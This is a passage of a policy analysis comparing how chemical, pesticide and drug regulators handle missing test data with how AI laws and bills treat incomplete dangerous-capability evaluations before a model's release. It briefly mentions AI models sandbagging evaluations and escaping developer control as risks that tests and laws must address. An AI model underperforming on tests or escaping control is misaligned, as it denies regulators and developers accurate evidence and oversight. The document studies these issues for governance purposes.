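| Regime | Legal test when data are missing | Who must produce the data | What happens meanwhile |
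|---|---|---|---|
| EU chemicals | The file must contain the required tests or a justification for leaving one out | Manufacturer or importer | No manufacture or import of a tonne or more a year |
| New US chemicals | The regulator must restrict the chemical enough to protect against unreasonable risk | Manufacturer or importer | Sale only within the restrictions |
| US pesticides with a new active ingredient | No unreasonable harm in the interim, use in the public interest, and too little time so far to do the studies | Company that registers the product | Sale, usually with 1 to 4 years to supply the data |
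| US drugs with accelerated approval | A serious disease, and evidence that makes a benefit reasonably likely | Company that sells the drug | Sale while further trials run |

### A ban on sale without data

Under REACH, the European Union's chemicals regulation, a company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must register it and submit test data on a fixed list of questions. *Registration, Evaluation, and Authorization of Chemicals (REACH) Is but the First Step* explains that the company may not make or import that much of the substance without registering it. The list of required tests grows at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year.

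The files were much less complete than the rule suggests. *REACH Compliance*, from Germany's environment ministry (BMUV), reports a screening of files for substances above 1,000 tonnes a year, which need the most tests. Only one file met the requirements on every point examined. The screeners could not reach a firm conclusion on 42% of the files, often because the company had used data on a similar substance or argued that a test was unnecessary.

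Germany's environment agency, Umweltbundesamt (2020), then examined the band from 100 to 1,000 tonnes and counted individual entries instead of whole files. On average, 45% of the entries for a given property, such as toxicity to a foetus, complied with the rules, 24% did not, and 31% remained undecided.

These results differ less than they appear to, because one non-compliant entry makes a whole file non-compliant. If a file had eight entries, each with an independent 45% chance of complying, only about one file in 600 would fully comply. Real entries are not independent, since a careful company probably does most of them well, but the calculation shows how almost no files can fully comply even when the average compliance rate for entries is moderate.

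Companies could register first and face a thorough check later, if at all. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) had to check at least 5% of the files in each band, and the European Commission (2019) proposed raising that minimum to 20%. *The "EU chemicals strategy for sustainability" questions regulatory toxicology* blames monitoring and enforcement more than the rule itself. Authorities have procedures for obtaining missing data, but these often fail because they take so much time and staff.

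When the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) demanded data from a particular company, it usually got them. According to ECHA figures covering more than ten years, it checked 1,780 files to varying degrees and found at least one failure in most of them. It had concluded 1,442 evaluations, of which 1,235 (86%) ended with compliant information.

A company can meet every REACH requirement for a substance sold in small amounts even if nobody has tested whether it causes cancer. *Analysis of health concerns not addressed by REACH for low tonnage chemicals* examined a database of over 20,000 registered substances and found that only 19% had data on all areas of health concern. For 62%, the data covered only short-term exposure, allergic sensitisation and genetic damage. Any requirement to close data gaps has this limit, because legislators or regulators must choose which questions a company has to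 answer.

The Commission considered stronger penalties for incomplete files. JD Supra's *REACHing For Resilience* describes a proposal to limit registrations to ten years, and ChemRadar, a consultancy's news service, reports that ECHA would have gained the power to revoke non-compliant registrations. In September 2025 the Commission's internal review board rejected a draft. According to National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026), the responsible commissioner announced in April 2026 that the full revision of REACH would not go ahead. The Commission will instead simplify the existing rules and strengthen enforcement against non-compliant imports, according to a paper from the Council of the European Union.

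Britain copied REACH when it left the EU, but gave companies with existing EU registrations years to submit their full data. In December 2025 the government postponed the deadlines. C&I's *EU REACH regulation* reports that they moved from October 2026, 2028 and 2030 to October 2029, 2030 and 2031. REACH bans the sale of substances without data, but these companies can sell theirs now and submit the full data later. Britain has been stricter with new substances. HSE's *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)* counts 51 completed checks since 2021, or 44% of the files in scope.

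### Restricting what the regulator cannot evaluate

Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act, a company must notify EPA before it makes a new chemical and hand over the data it has. Unlike REACH, the act sets no minimum list of tests for this notice. If EPA has too little information to make a reasoned evaluation of the chemical's effects, it must issue an order that prohibits or limits the chemical's manufacture, sale or use as far as necessary to protect against unreasonable risk. The company may sell the chemical within those limits while it develops the missing information.

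In 2016, Congress required EPA to restrict a new chemical when it lacks enough information to evaluate the chemical's risks. Before then, EPA could impose such restrictions, but if it did nothing within 90 days, the company could start production. Under the amendment, the company must wait until EPA makes a decision.

When EPA lacks the data to evaluate a chemical, it can order limits on it without showing that it is dangerous. These orders are the nearest legal counterpart to precautionary classification, but EPA must still decide which limits are strict enough for a danger it cannot evaluate. An order also affects whether anyone collects the missing data. A company that wants looser limits has a reason to pay for tests, while one that can make money within the limits may never run them.

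Nobody can observe the harm that an order prevented, so the outcome is harder to measure than under REACH, where auditors can count missing studies.

### Selling a pesticide while the studies are done

EPA normally registers a pesticide only if the data show that it will not cause unreasonable harm to people or the environment. EPA's *Conditional Pesticide Registration* describes how, by the 1970s, scientific standards had risen so that EPA had to reject a new product for lack of data while an identical older one stayed on sale. In 1978 Congress let EPA register products similar to existing ones on condition that the company supplied the data later. Congress also allowed this for new uses of existing products and, under stricter conditions, for new active ingredients.

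EPA can approve a new ingredient while data are missing only if the company has not had enough time to produce them since EPA first required them. Neither high cost nor the company's own delay is an excuse. High cost was an excuse under the missing-information rule in environmental review. EPA must also find that use in the meantime will cause no unreasonable harm and is in the public interest. The senator who sponsored the provision expected EPA to use it only in "the truly exceptional case".

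Nobody knew how many pesticides were conditionally registered in 2011. EPA's database listed 11,205 of 16,156 active pesticides, or 69%, but this figure was wrong. *Pesticides* (2013), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, gives two reasons. Staff could not change a product's status in the database after the company had supplied its data. They had also recorded products as conditionally registered when the conditions had nothing to do with missing data, such as a change to the warnings on the packaging.

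EPA also had no reliable way to tell whether the studies had arrived. Twenty product managers each tracked about 800 registrations with spreadsheets, handwritten notes and memory. GAO had reported in 1986 that EPA lacked a tracking system, and EPA had replied that it was developing one.

In two cases, EPA went years without receiving or reviewing studies of a pesticide's effects. It registered the weedkiller foramsulfuron in November 2002 and required two studies of its effects on plants by December 2004. In 2012 a routine review found that the company had never submitted them. The same year, EPA discovered that it had not reviewed a study on honeybees and the insecticide acetamiprid, which a company had submitted in 2001, before the product was registered.

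EPA's own analysis of 544 registrations was much more favourable. EPA said companies had completed 96% of the required actions on time, but GAO could not verify this, partly because EPA could not find some of the supporting documents. EPA officials could not recall cancelling a registration because of the later data, although some of the data had led to minor changes. Their first judgements may have been sound, or they may have seen too few of the late studies to know whether they were.

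The system has since improved. By June 2024, according to GAO, EPA was tracking conditional registrations automatically and had stopped using them for new active ingredients. Those are the products EPA knows least about. EPA's *Status of Conditional Registrations under FIFRA sec.3(c)(7)(C) from 2000 through 2023* reports that few requirements from earlier approvals remain uncompleted.

### The nanosilver cases

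Courts have also limited what EPA may leave for later. Nanosilver consists of very small silver particles that suppress bacteria and mould in plastics and textiles. Scientific advisers told EPA in 2009 that it might behave differently in the body from ordinary silver. EPA conditionally registered one nanosilver product in 2011. The Ninth Circuit struck down part of that decision in 2013 because EPA had not followed its own rule for deciding which risks needed to be reduced.

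EPA registered a second product, NSPW, in May 2015 for four years. It did not know exactly how toxic the particles were, so it calculated how toxic they would have to be to cause concern. The answer was 5 to 53 times as toxic as ordinary silver in plastics, and 19 to 190 times in textiles. The court accepted this method, which is useful because it shows how wrong the regulator could be before its decision would change.

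The registration failed on the public-interest test. EPA had argued that NSPW could reduce silver releases into the environment, because it used less silver than existing products and released less of it. In *NRDC v. USEPA*, Judge Melloy (2017) pointed out that this argument assumed manufacturers would switch from ordinary silver to NSPW and would not add it to many products that had contained no silver. If one furniture maker kept using ordinary silver and another began using NSPW, total silver releases would rise.

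EPA had no evidence for either assumption, and the court vacated the registration. The court held that EPA could wait for data on long-term risk, but had to support its claim of public benefit before the product went on sale. It did not require certainty, and suggested that sales of the first nanosilver product might have provided some of the evidence. The distinction is sensible, because the expected benefit is the reason for allowing sales before the risk data are available.

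### Approving a drug before anyone confirms its benefit

Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to approve some drugs for serious diseases before trials show that patients live longer or feel better. The company can rely on a substitute measure, such as a shrinking tumour, if that measure is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The FDA can then require confirmatory trials, which usually run while doctors are already prescribing the drug.

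*Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), counts 278 accelerated approvals by the end of 2021. In May 2022, 104 of them had incomplete confirmatory trials, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four were between five and almost twelve years late.

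The 35 late cases are about a third of the approvals with unfinished trials but 13% of all approvals. Neither figure includes trials that finished late, and many of the unfinished trials were not yet due. A study in JAMA Health Forum, as HCPLive reports, found that companies had missed the agreed date for most confirmatory trials. The inspector general's count cannot show how many companies will never finish their trials, since a late trial may still produce a result.

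Some delays have understandable causes. Medical Economics lists changes in a disease's standard treatment and in a drug's ownership among the common ones. Approval itself probably makes a trial harder to run, because patients who can get the drug by prescription have less reason to risk a placebo.

In late 2022 Congress gave FDA more power to ensure that a confirmatory trial is under way before it approves a drug. Companies must also report on progress every six months, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, and the law sets out clearer procedures for withdrawing an approval. A company that has already begun recruiting patients is more likely to finish its trial, but these changes do not guarantee that the original approval was sound. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* raised concerns about FDA's use of the pathway for 3 of the 24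 drugs it reviewed.

### Why companies finish the tests, or don't

Deadlines alone did little to get missing data submitted. EPA could have cancelled foramsulfuron's registration when the studies did not arrive, but someone first had to notice that they were missing. ECHA had more success when it asked a specific company for specific data and followed up.

With automatic expiry, less would depend on the regulator's attention. If foramsulfuron's registration had lapsed in December 2004 unless the company submitted the studies, the company would have had a strong reason to submit them. But expiry should depend on what the company does. In the acetamiprid case, a registration that expired unless EPA had reviewed the study would have punished the company for the agency's neglect. NSPW's registration had a four-year term, but the court ended it halfway through, so the case doesn't show whether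 expiry works.

A power to withdraw a product is useful only if the regulator is willing to use it when people depend on the product. By the inspector general's count, 13% of FDA's accelerated approvals had ended in withdrawal, which is more than EPA officials could recall for pesticides. But half of those withdrawals came after January 2021, in roughly the last year of the programme's first three decades. FDA's approval of the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm in 2021 had drawn wide criticism of the programme, so the timing suggests that scrutiny mattered as well as legal power.

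Companies often have a financial reason to delay tests that are due after a product goes on sale. They pay for the studies but keep earning from sales while the studies are unfinished, so a company that expects a bad result gains by taking longer. HHS OIG estimates that the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent over $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on 18 drugs with overdue trials. REACH instead bans sales until a company submits data, so an honest company loses sales until it has finished testing, while a careless one can start selling sooner by submitting a weak file.

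Checking also needs funding, and a 2012 law directed money from pesticide fees to EPA's tracking system. Companies that benefited from conditional registration therefore helped pay to supervise it.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

A pesticide's active ingredient stays the same while the studies missing at EPA's approval are completed, but an AI developer can change a hosted model's tools, safeguards and computing budget within days. A law modeled on conditional registration would therefore need to specify which changes require a new test.

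The time scales also differ. EPA gives companies one to four years to complete a test, but Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview two months after it released Claude Opus 4.6. If an AI developer had four years, few people might still be using the model when the result arrived, though the result could still matter if the model's weights had been published.

Chemical and drug regulators can usually name the missing study and say how to do it. An AI regulator could do the same for an uplift trial with novices, but setting a deadline would not create a method for detecting sandbagging. Chemical and drug regulators sometimes face a milder version of this problem. With nanosilver, for example, scientists disagreed about whether to measure the particles by mass, number or surface area.

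Regulators can stop sales of a pesticide or drug, although residues remain in the soil and some patients have already taken the drug. Expiry and withdrawal could work similarly for a hosted model, but not for published weights.

These laws mainly concern harm from ordinary use, which tends to grow with the number of people exposed, so REACH can reasonably require fewer tests when a company sells less of a chemical. Requiring fewer tests for AI models with few users would be unsafe where the concern is biological weapons.

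## What AI laws and bills require when tests are incomplete

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on the most capable AI models. The European Union has a binding AI Act and a voluntary code that explains how to comply with it. None of these requires developers to answer every open question about a model's dangerous capabilities before release.

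Congress has not passed a law on the subject, though Tam, in *United States*, describes several bipartisan proposals for audits, tests before release and powers to suspend a model. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think it is still unclear what the party will do about AI.

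The table compares the laws and the main proposals on five questions. "Not stated" means that summaries of a bill don't answer the question, though its full text may.

| Text and status | Must the developer test? | Must it state gaps? | Must it close them? | Who decides on release? | What if the review is unfinished? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary, under a binding act) | Yes | Yes, to the regulator | No, but it must allow for them | Developer | Developer must first judge the risk acceptable |
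| California's SB 53 (in force) | As its own framework provides | No express duty | Only if its framework requires it | Developer | No rule, unless its framework has one |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much as in California | Much as in California | Much as in California | Developer | Much as in California |
| Illinois' SB 315 (enacted, audits from 2028) | Much as in California, with audits | Much as in California | Much as in California | Developer | Much as in California |
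| Executive Order 14409 (in force, voluntary) | No, but it can let the government test | Framework unpublished | Framework unpublished | Developer, on paper | Framework unpublished |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (proposed) | Must take part in government tests | Must hand over information on request | No | Developer, once it takes part | Release need not wait for results |
| American AI Security Act (proposed) | Government reviews the model | Not stated | Not stated | Government, if it meets its deadline | Developer may release after the deadline |
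| FRONTIER Act, revised (proposed) | Independent organisations evaluate the model | Not stated | Not stated | Developer, unless the government blocks release | Not stated |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators test the model | Not stated | Model must meet government standards | Developer, unless the government blocks release | Not stated |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Independent organisations evaluate the model | Not stated | Not stated | Government | Release waits for approval |
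| Anthropic's draft bill (not introduced) | Yes, with outside reviews | Not stated | Not stated | Developer, unless a judge halts the model | Release can go ahead |

### Europe's safety margin

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to test them and to assess and reduce "systemic risks", a term that covers large-scale harm, such as from a model helping with biological weapons. The Code of Practice sets out one way to do this. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as voluntary, but a company that does not sign it must comply with the act another way. The European Commission says the code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies whose models fall under the systemic-risk rules.

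Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the developer defines levels of danger for each of the main risks, based on what a model can do, including at least one level that its own model has not reached. The developer then tests the model, decides whether the risk is acceptable, and may release the model only if it is.

The developer must include a safety margin in that decision to allow for the possibility that the model will become more capable after the tests, that the tests missed some of its capabilities, and that people will get around the safeguards. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin likewise reads the code as requiring a margin that accounts for gaps or limitations in the evaluations.

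Suppose, for example, that a level of danger begins at 60% on a virology test and the model scores 50%. If better elicitation has raised scores on similar tests by about 15 points, adding a 15-point margin brings the model's score to 65%, above the threshold. The developer must then choose safeguards for that level of danger, even though no test has shown that the model has reached it, which is close to precautionary classification.

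With a margin of 5 points, the same score would leave the model below the line. The code requires an "appropriate" margin but doesn't specify a number, and developers may be unable to justify the number they choose, as Anthropic found with its sixfold margin. The regulator therefore has to judge the reasons for the margin as well as the test results.

The developer gives those reasons in a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The developer must explain why the risk is acceptable, including its safety margin, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. It must also explain how it decided to go ahead and state whether outsiders contributed to the decision. The requirement to describe conditions is valuable because it makes the developer describe how it could turn out to be wrong, which was missing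 from the system cards that Reed and colleagues reviewed.

The code also requires a developer to use independent outside evaluators unless its model is similar to one already shown to be safe. If the developer looks for qualified evaluators and cannot find any, it may continue without them, but it must count their absence as additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The report is due by the time of release. If the AI Office accepts that the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must still judge the risk and give its reasons for going ahead by the time of release.

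These reports are less useful to the public than to the regulator. The developer has to publish a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce the risk, so outsiders may never learn how large a margin it used. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

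### State laws that enforce a developer's own promises

California's AI law, *SB 53*, has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they set capability thresholds, assess whether a model has reached them, and use the results when deciding whether to release it.

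SB 53 lets the company choose its tests and thresholds. If the company promises in its framework to run a laboratory trial with novices before any release, it breaks the law by releasing a model without one, but if the framework says only that the company "may consider" such a trial, the company can skip it. SB 53 can therefore make a voluntary closure requirement enforceable, but it does not require companies to adopt one.

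A company can also change its promises, though it must publish the new framework and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. This makes it harder to weaken a policy without anyone noticing, but a company that finds a promised test too expensive can still remove the promise before releasing its next model.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a report, before or at release, that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of any outside evaluators. AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) lists frameworks, risk assessments and transparency reports as the law's main duties for these developers. The law does not expressly require them to list the questions their assessments left unanswered.

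The law partly makes up for this by banning companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. For example, if a company ran only a short multiple-choice quiz, its claim that it had "tested for biological risk and found none" could be literally true and still mislead. But the law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time, and a company that simply publishes its quiz score may not have misled anyone. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of a company large enough to have these duties.

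California's SB 53 also leaves a gap in how it defines a release. It requires a report for a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A "Pro" version such as GPT-5.4 Pro probably differs from the standard model only in using more computation when it runs, so it is doubtful whether a similar product would need a separate report.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 went further than California's SB 53. It would have prohibited releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a developer would have had to judge whether a question its tests left unanswered made the risk unreasonable. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the act much closer to SB 53.

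Illinois's SB 315 contains the same transparency requirements as the other two states' laws and also requires third-party audits of whether companies comply with their own safety policies, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. Tam writes that the audits will be annual and begin in 2028.

An auditor could discover that a company had skipped a test it had promised. EPA sometimes took years to notice when pesticide companies did this. But a compliance audit would not reveal that the company's framework had left out an important test. This limitation is serious because most frameworks scored low in SaferAI's review.

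### Federal review that is voluntary on paper

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in June 2026. It told a group led by the National Security Agency to develop a framework under which developers give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). The order describes this access as voluntary.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that it is unclear which models the framework covers. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether a developer must tell the government about measurement gaps, or what happens if the government's testers need more than 30 days.

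Thirty days is enough for some tests. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues propose a minimum of 20 business days, or about four weeks, for outside evaluators, and OpenAI took 25 days to conclude that GPT-6 Astra met its Critical threshold. But thirty days is much too short for a laboratory trial like the eight-week one run in 2025, unless the developer starts the trial before giving the government access.

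Several commentators argue that the government already approves releases in practice. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the government made Anthropic suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Later that month, OpenAI initially offered GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organisations that the federal government had vetted. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) cites both cases as evidence of an involuntary preapproval system. The Center for American Progress, which is well to the foundation's left, similarly calls the framework "voluntary" in name only.

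The two cases are good evidence that the administration can stop or narrow a release, but weaker evidence of a regular system in which every model needs approval. Both happened before August 1, when the framework was due, so neither shows how officials have applied it since. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that the order against Anthropic's Fable 5 contradicted the administration's stated approach of having companies share their models voluntarily.

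The government also acted under criteria the public has not seen. Officials may have had evidence of a specific danger, or may have acted because they could not rule one out. Without the criteria, developers cannot predict which open questions will delay their next model, and the public cannot tell whether officials are being too cautious or not cautious enough.

In September, Trump and six AI companies signed a separate accord on superintelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. On December 3, the president's AI task force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates. According to a White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to engage an outside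 auditor and set up an internal team to check the safety of its models by December 31. The companies also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

None of these dates has legal force. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as nonbinding. The order is also odd, since auditors could start work a month before a company has minimum standards for them to check. The published milestones cover staff, controls and oversight, but include no rule for inconclusive tests.

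### Bills that would let the government stop a release

Some bills would let officials block a model, and others would require the developer to get approval before releasing it. The difference matters most when tests are incomplete. If an official is unsure and does nothing, the developer can release the model under the first kind of bill but not under the second.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and bar developers from deploying an advanced model unless they took part. The department could demand the model's code, training data and weights, and a developer that deployed without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. But release would depend on participation, not on the test results, so a developer that had handed over everything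 requested could release its model while the department was still testing it, or after the tests proved inconclusive.

The American AI Security Act would give the government 30 days to review a model and let it extend the review once. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy the model. US chemical law had a similar default until 2016. This default would protect companies from an agency that is slow or short of staff, but it would also let them release a model while the government still had unanswered questions. Such a deadline also gives developers a reason to answer the government's questions slowly, unless the review period starts only when the government has the information it needs.

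Three other proposals would give the government more control. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that the revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026. It would require approval before each release of an advanced model, and independent organisations would evaluate the models. Hashim and colleagues write that the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Of these proposals, it comes closest to a closure requirement, because a developer could not release a model while its review was unfinished. But the regulator could still approve a model whose tests had left an important question open, so the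 bill's effect would depend heavily on the standard of proof.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The act would apply earlier than a rule on public release, and several models have already caused harm before they were released.

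The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast a company's models become more capable or the resources it puts into developing them, and require a given level of human oversight. A limit on inputs such as computing power could be useful where nobody knows how to close a measurement gap, because officials can check how much computing a company uses without knowing what the resulting model can do. Such a limit is crude, since a company may find a way to build a more dangerous model with less computing.

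Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three bills but criticise its timetable. Emergency powers to halt a model would begin almost immediately, while most other measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress had passed the bill in December 2026, those measures would not have started until mid-2028.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) shows that it covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training and any later substantial modification. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), that version would have barred states from adding new obligations on transparency, audits and incident reports. In November, Trahan proposed keeping state laws that give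 more protection.

The revised bill, like MONITOR, relies on independent organisations to evaluate models, but it has no binding federal safety standards. Without them, regulators could adapt their judgement to each model, which is useful while the science of testing is changing quickly. But when test results are inconclusive, developers would find it harder to predict whether the government would block a release, and regulators would find it harder to justify blocking one.

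Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators have also worked on a draft bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and override state AI laws. Under a duty of care, a court could decide after an accident whether it had been reasonable to release the model with incomplete testing. This gives companies a reason to take gaps in testing seriously even without a fixed list of tests, but the court's decision would come too late to protect the people harmed in the accident.

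Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. It would cover systems that a company already offers to others, and incidents that occur outside structured testing. The break-in at Hugging Face led to the bill, but the bill might not have covered it, because the break-in began during a test and involved an unreleased model.

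### What companies support

Anthropic has written an AI safety bill and circulated it among lawmakers. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the bill would require developers to test their models for serious risks and publish reports on new ones. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each developer and its models. If they found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, they would have 72 hours to tell the department. The developer could pay the evaluators, but the payment could not depend on their conclusions.

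The government could stop a model only to prevent a foreseeable disaster in the near future that would cause more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington.

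These conditions put the burden of missing evidence on the government. If OpenAI had wanted to release GPT-6 Astra in early August 2026, when it could not yet rule out the Critical level, the Commerce Department would have needed evidence of a foreseeable and imminent catastrophe. An admission that nobody could rule one out would probably not have been enough. The government's case would have been stronger in September, after OpenAI finished its tests. A judge applying Anthropic's standard would probably also want a much higher probability of danger than the roughly 5% that justified cheap safeguards in the earlier example.

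Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The bill would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model, which is one reason to agree. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the bill would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

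The draft has an advantage over current practice because a company would know the legal test in advance and could defend itself before a judge. Anthropic has an obvious interest in these protections after the suspension of its own models. A legislature could address much of Hashim's objection by keeping the judge and the published criteria while letting the government impose a temporary limit when a serious question is still open.

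Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports. The company wrote in June that states should keep full authority to legislate without a strong federal law, so the override fits that position only if the draft itself counts as strong.

OpenAI has also accepted some outside control while objecting to how the government exercises it. When it limited the first release of GPT-5.6, it described the limit as the best way to work with the administration towards wider access, but said that government vetting of this kind should not be the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed Illinois' SB 315, which includes outside audits. Several technology trade groups opposed the bill, including one backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

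OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the European code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to comply with the AI Act, but it has not committed to the code's safety margin or to its rule for cases where outside evaluations are missing.

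## Applying the environmental duty to an AI release

Most of the AI laws and bills described above don't specify which open questions a developer must answer before release. The missing-information rule did this for US agencies by requiring them to obtain essential information if they could afford it, and to meet demanding disclosure requirements for the rest.

Applied to AI, the rule would replace a general argument about waiting with two narrower questions about each measurement gap: could the missing information change the release decision, and how much would it cost to obtain? People who disagree about waiting in general may still agree on the answers. But the rule would not satisfy anyone who thinks some risks should stop a release, because a developer could always go ahead once it had done the analysis properly.

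### Why environmental law does not already apply

NEPA covers federal agencies, and a company does not formally need federal approval to release an AI model. Aagaard explains that a private project can still count as a federal action if it cannot go forward without federal approval. A licence of the kind the MONITOR Act would create would probably meet this condition. A power only to block releases might not, because the developer could go ahead if the government did nothing. Many states have similar environmental laws, some of which apply directly to private actions.

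Even with a federal licence, someone would have to show that the harm from a model is an environmental effect. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Metropolitan Edison Co. et al. v. People Against Nuclear Energy et al* (1983). In 1979 one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had a serious accident while the other was shut down for refuelling. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept the undamaged reactor shut until it could decide whether the plant was safe to run. Opponents argued that the Commission also had to consider the psychological harm a restart could do to people living nearby.

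The Court disagreed. It held that Congress chose to protect health by protecting the physical environment, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary (1983). NEPA therefore covers an effect only if it has a reasonably close causal relationship to a change in that environment. Dougherty (1983), who argues that health effects deserve the highest priority under NEPA, found the result hard to fault but wrote that the opinion left several issues unresolved.

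A virus that someone made with a model's help would change the physical environment, and that change would directly cause illness. The connection between the licence and the virus is weaker because a criminal would have to act in between, and a court could decide either way. A cyberattack that opened a dam would raise the same problem. One that emptied bank accounts would probably fall outside NEPA, because it would change nothing physical.

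Winning this argument might achieve little, because the government-wide rule on missing information no longer exists and a court could treat an AI licensing process as functionally equivalent to environmental review, as one did with EPA's pesticide procedure. A legislature that wants the duty to apply to AI should write it into an AI law.

### Earlier proposals to borrow the idea

Legal scholars have proposed similar statements for software since at least 2017. Selbst (2017), in *Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing*, argued that police departments should publish an "algorithmic impact statement" before they adopt software that predicts crime. The departments would assess how well each option works and whether it discriminates, and the public could comment. Selbst's main reason was that police did not investigate the effects of the software they bought, so the information might never exist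 unless they had a duty to produce it. He noted that critics call NEPA slow, costly and toothless, but thought much of this criticism concerned its details rather than its core principles.

*Algorithmic Impact Assessments Report* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) extended the idea to automated decisions throughout government, so that the people affected could help judge whether a system was acceptable. The AI Now Institute's *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* presents this framework as a complement to Selbst's.

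These proposals mainly concern unfair treatment by public agencies, but some lessons also apply to dangerous capabilities. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2023) found from the history of impact assessments that assessors construct "impacts" in order to evaluate a system, so it matters who defines them. If a developer defined biological risk as a score on written questions, its statement could be complete by that definition and still omit laboratory work.

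The other lesson is that a duty to assess harm does not always include a duty to act on the findings. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes racial impact statements, in which states such as Iowa and Minnesota predict how a proposed criminal law would affect minority groups. Legislators may pass the law whatever the prediction. The paper contrasts these with environmental statements, which it describes as requiring action in response to harm. That description appears to refer to California's law, because NEPA also lets an agency go ahead once it has done the analysis.

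The proposal closest to dangerous-capability evaluations is stricter than NEPA. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that developers list and justify the assumptions behind their tests, and that outside experts review the justifications. Developers would have to show, for example, that they had considered every relevant way the model could cause harm, and that they had adequately elicited its capabilities. They would also have to defend their choice of test tasks, since a model's failure at a test is reassuring only if the dangerous task requires the ability tested. If the justifications were inadequate, development and some deployments would stop.

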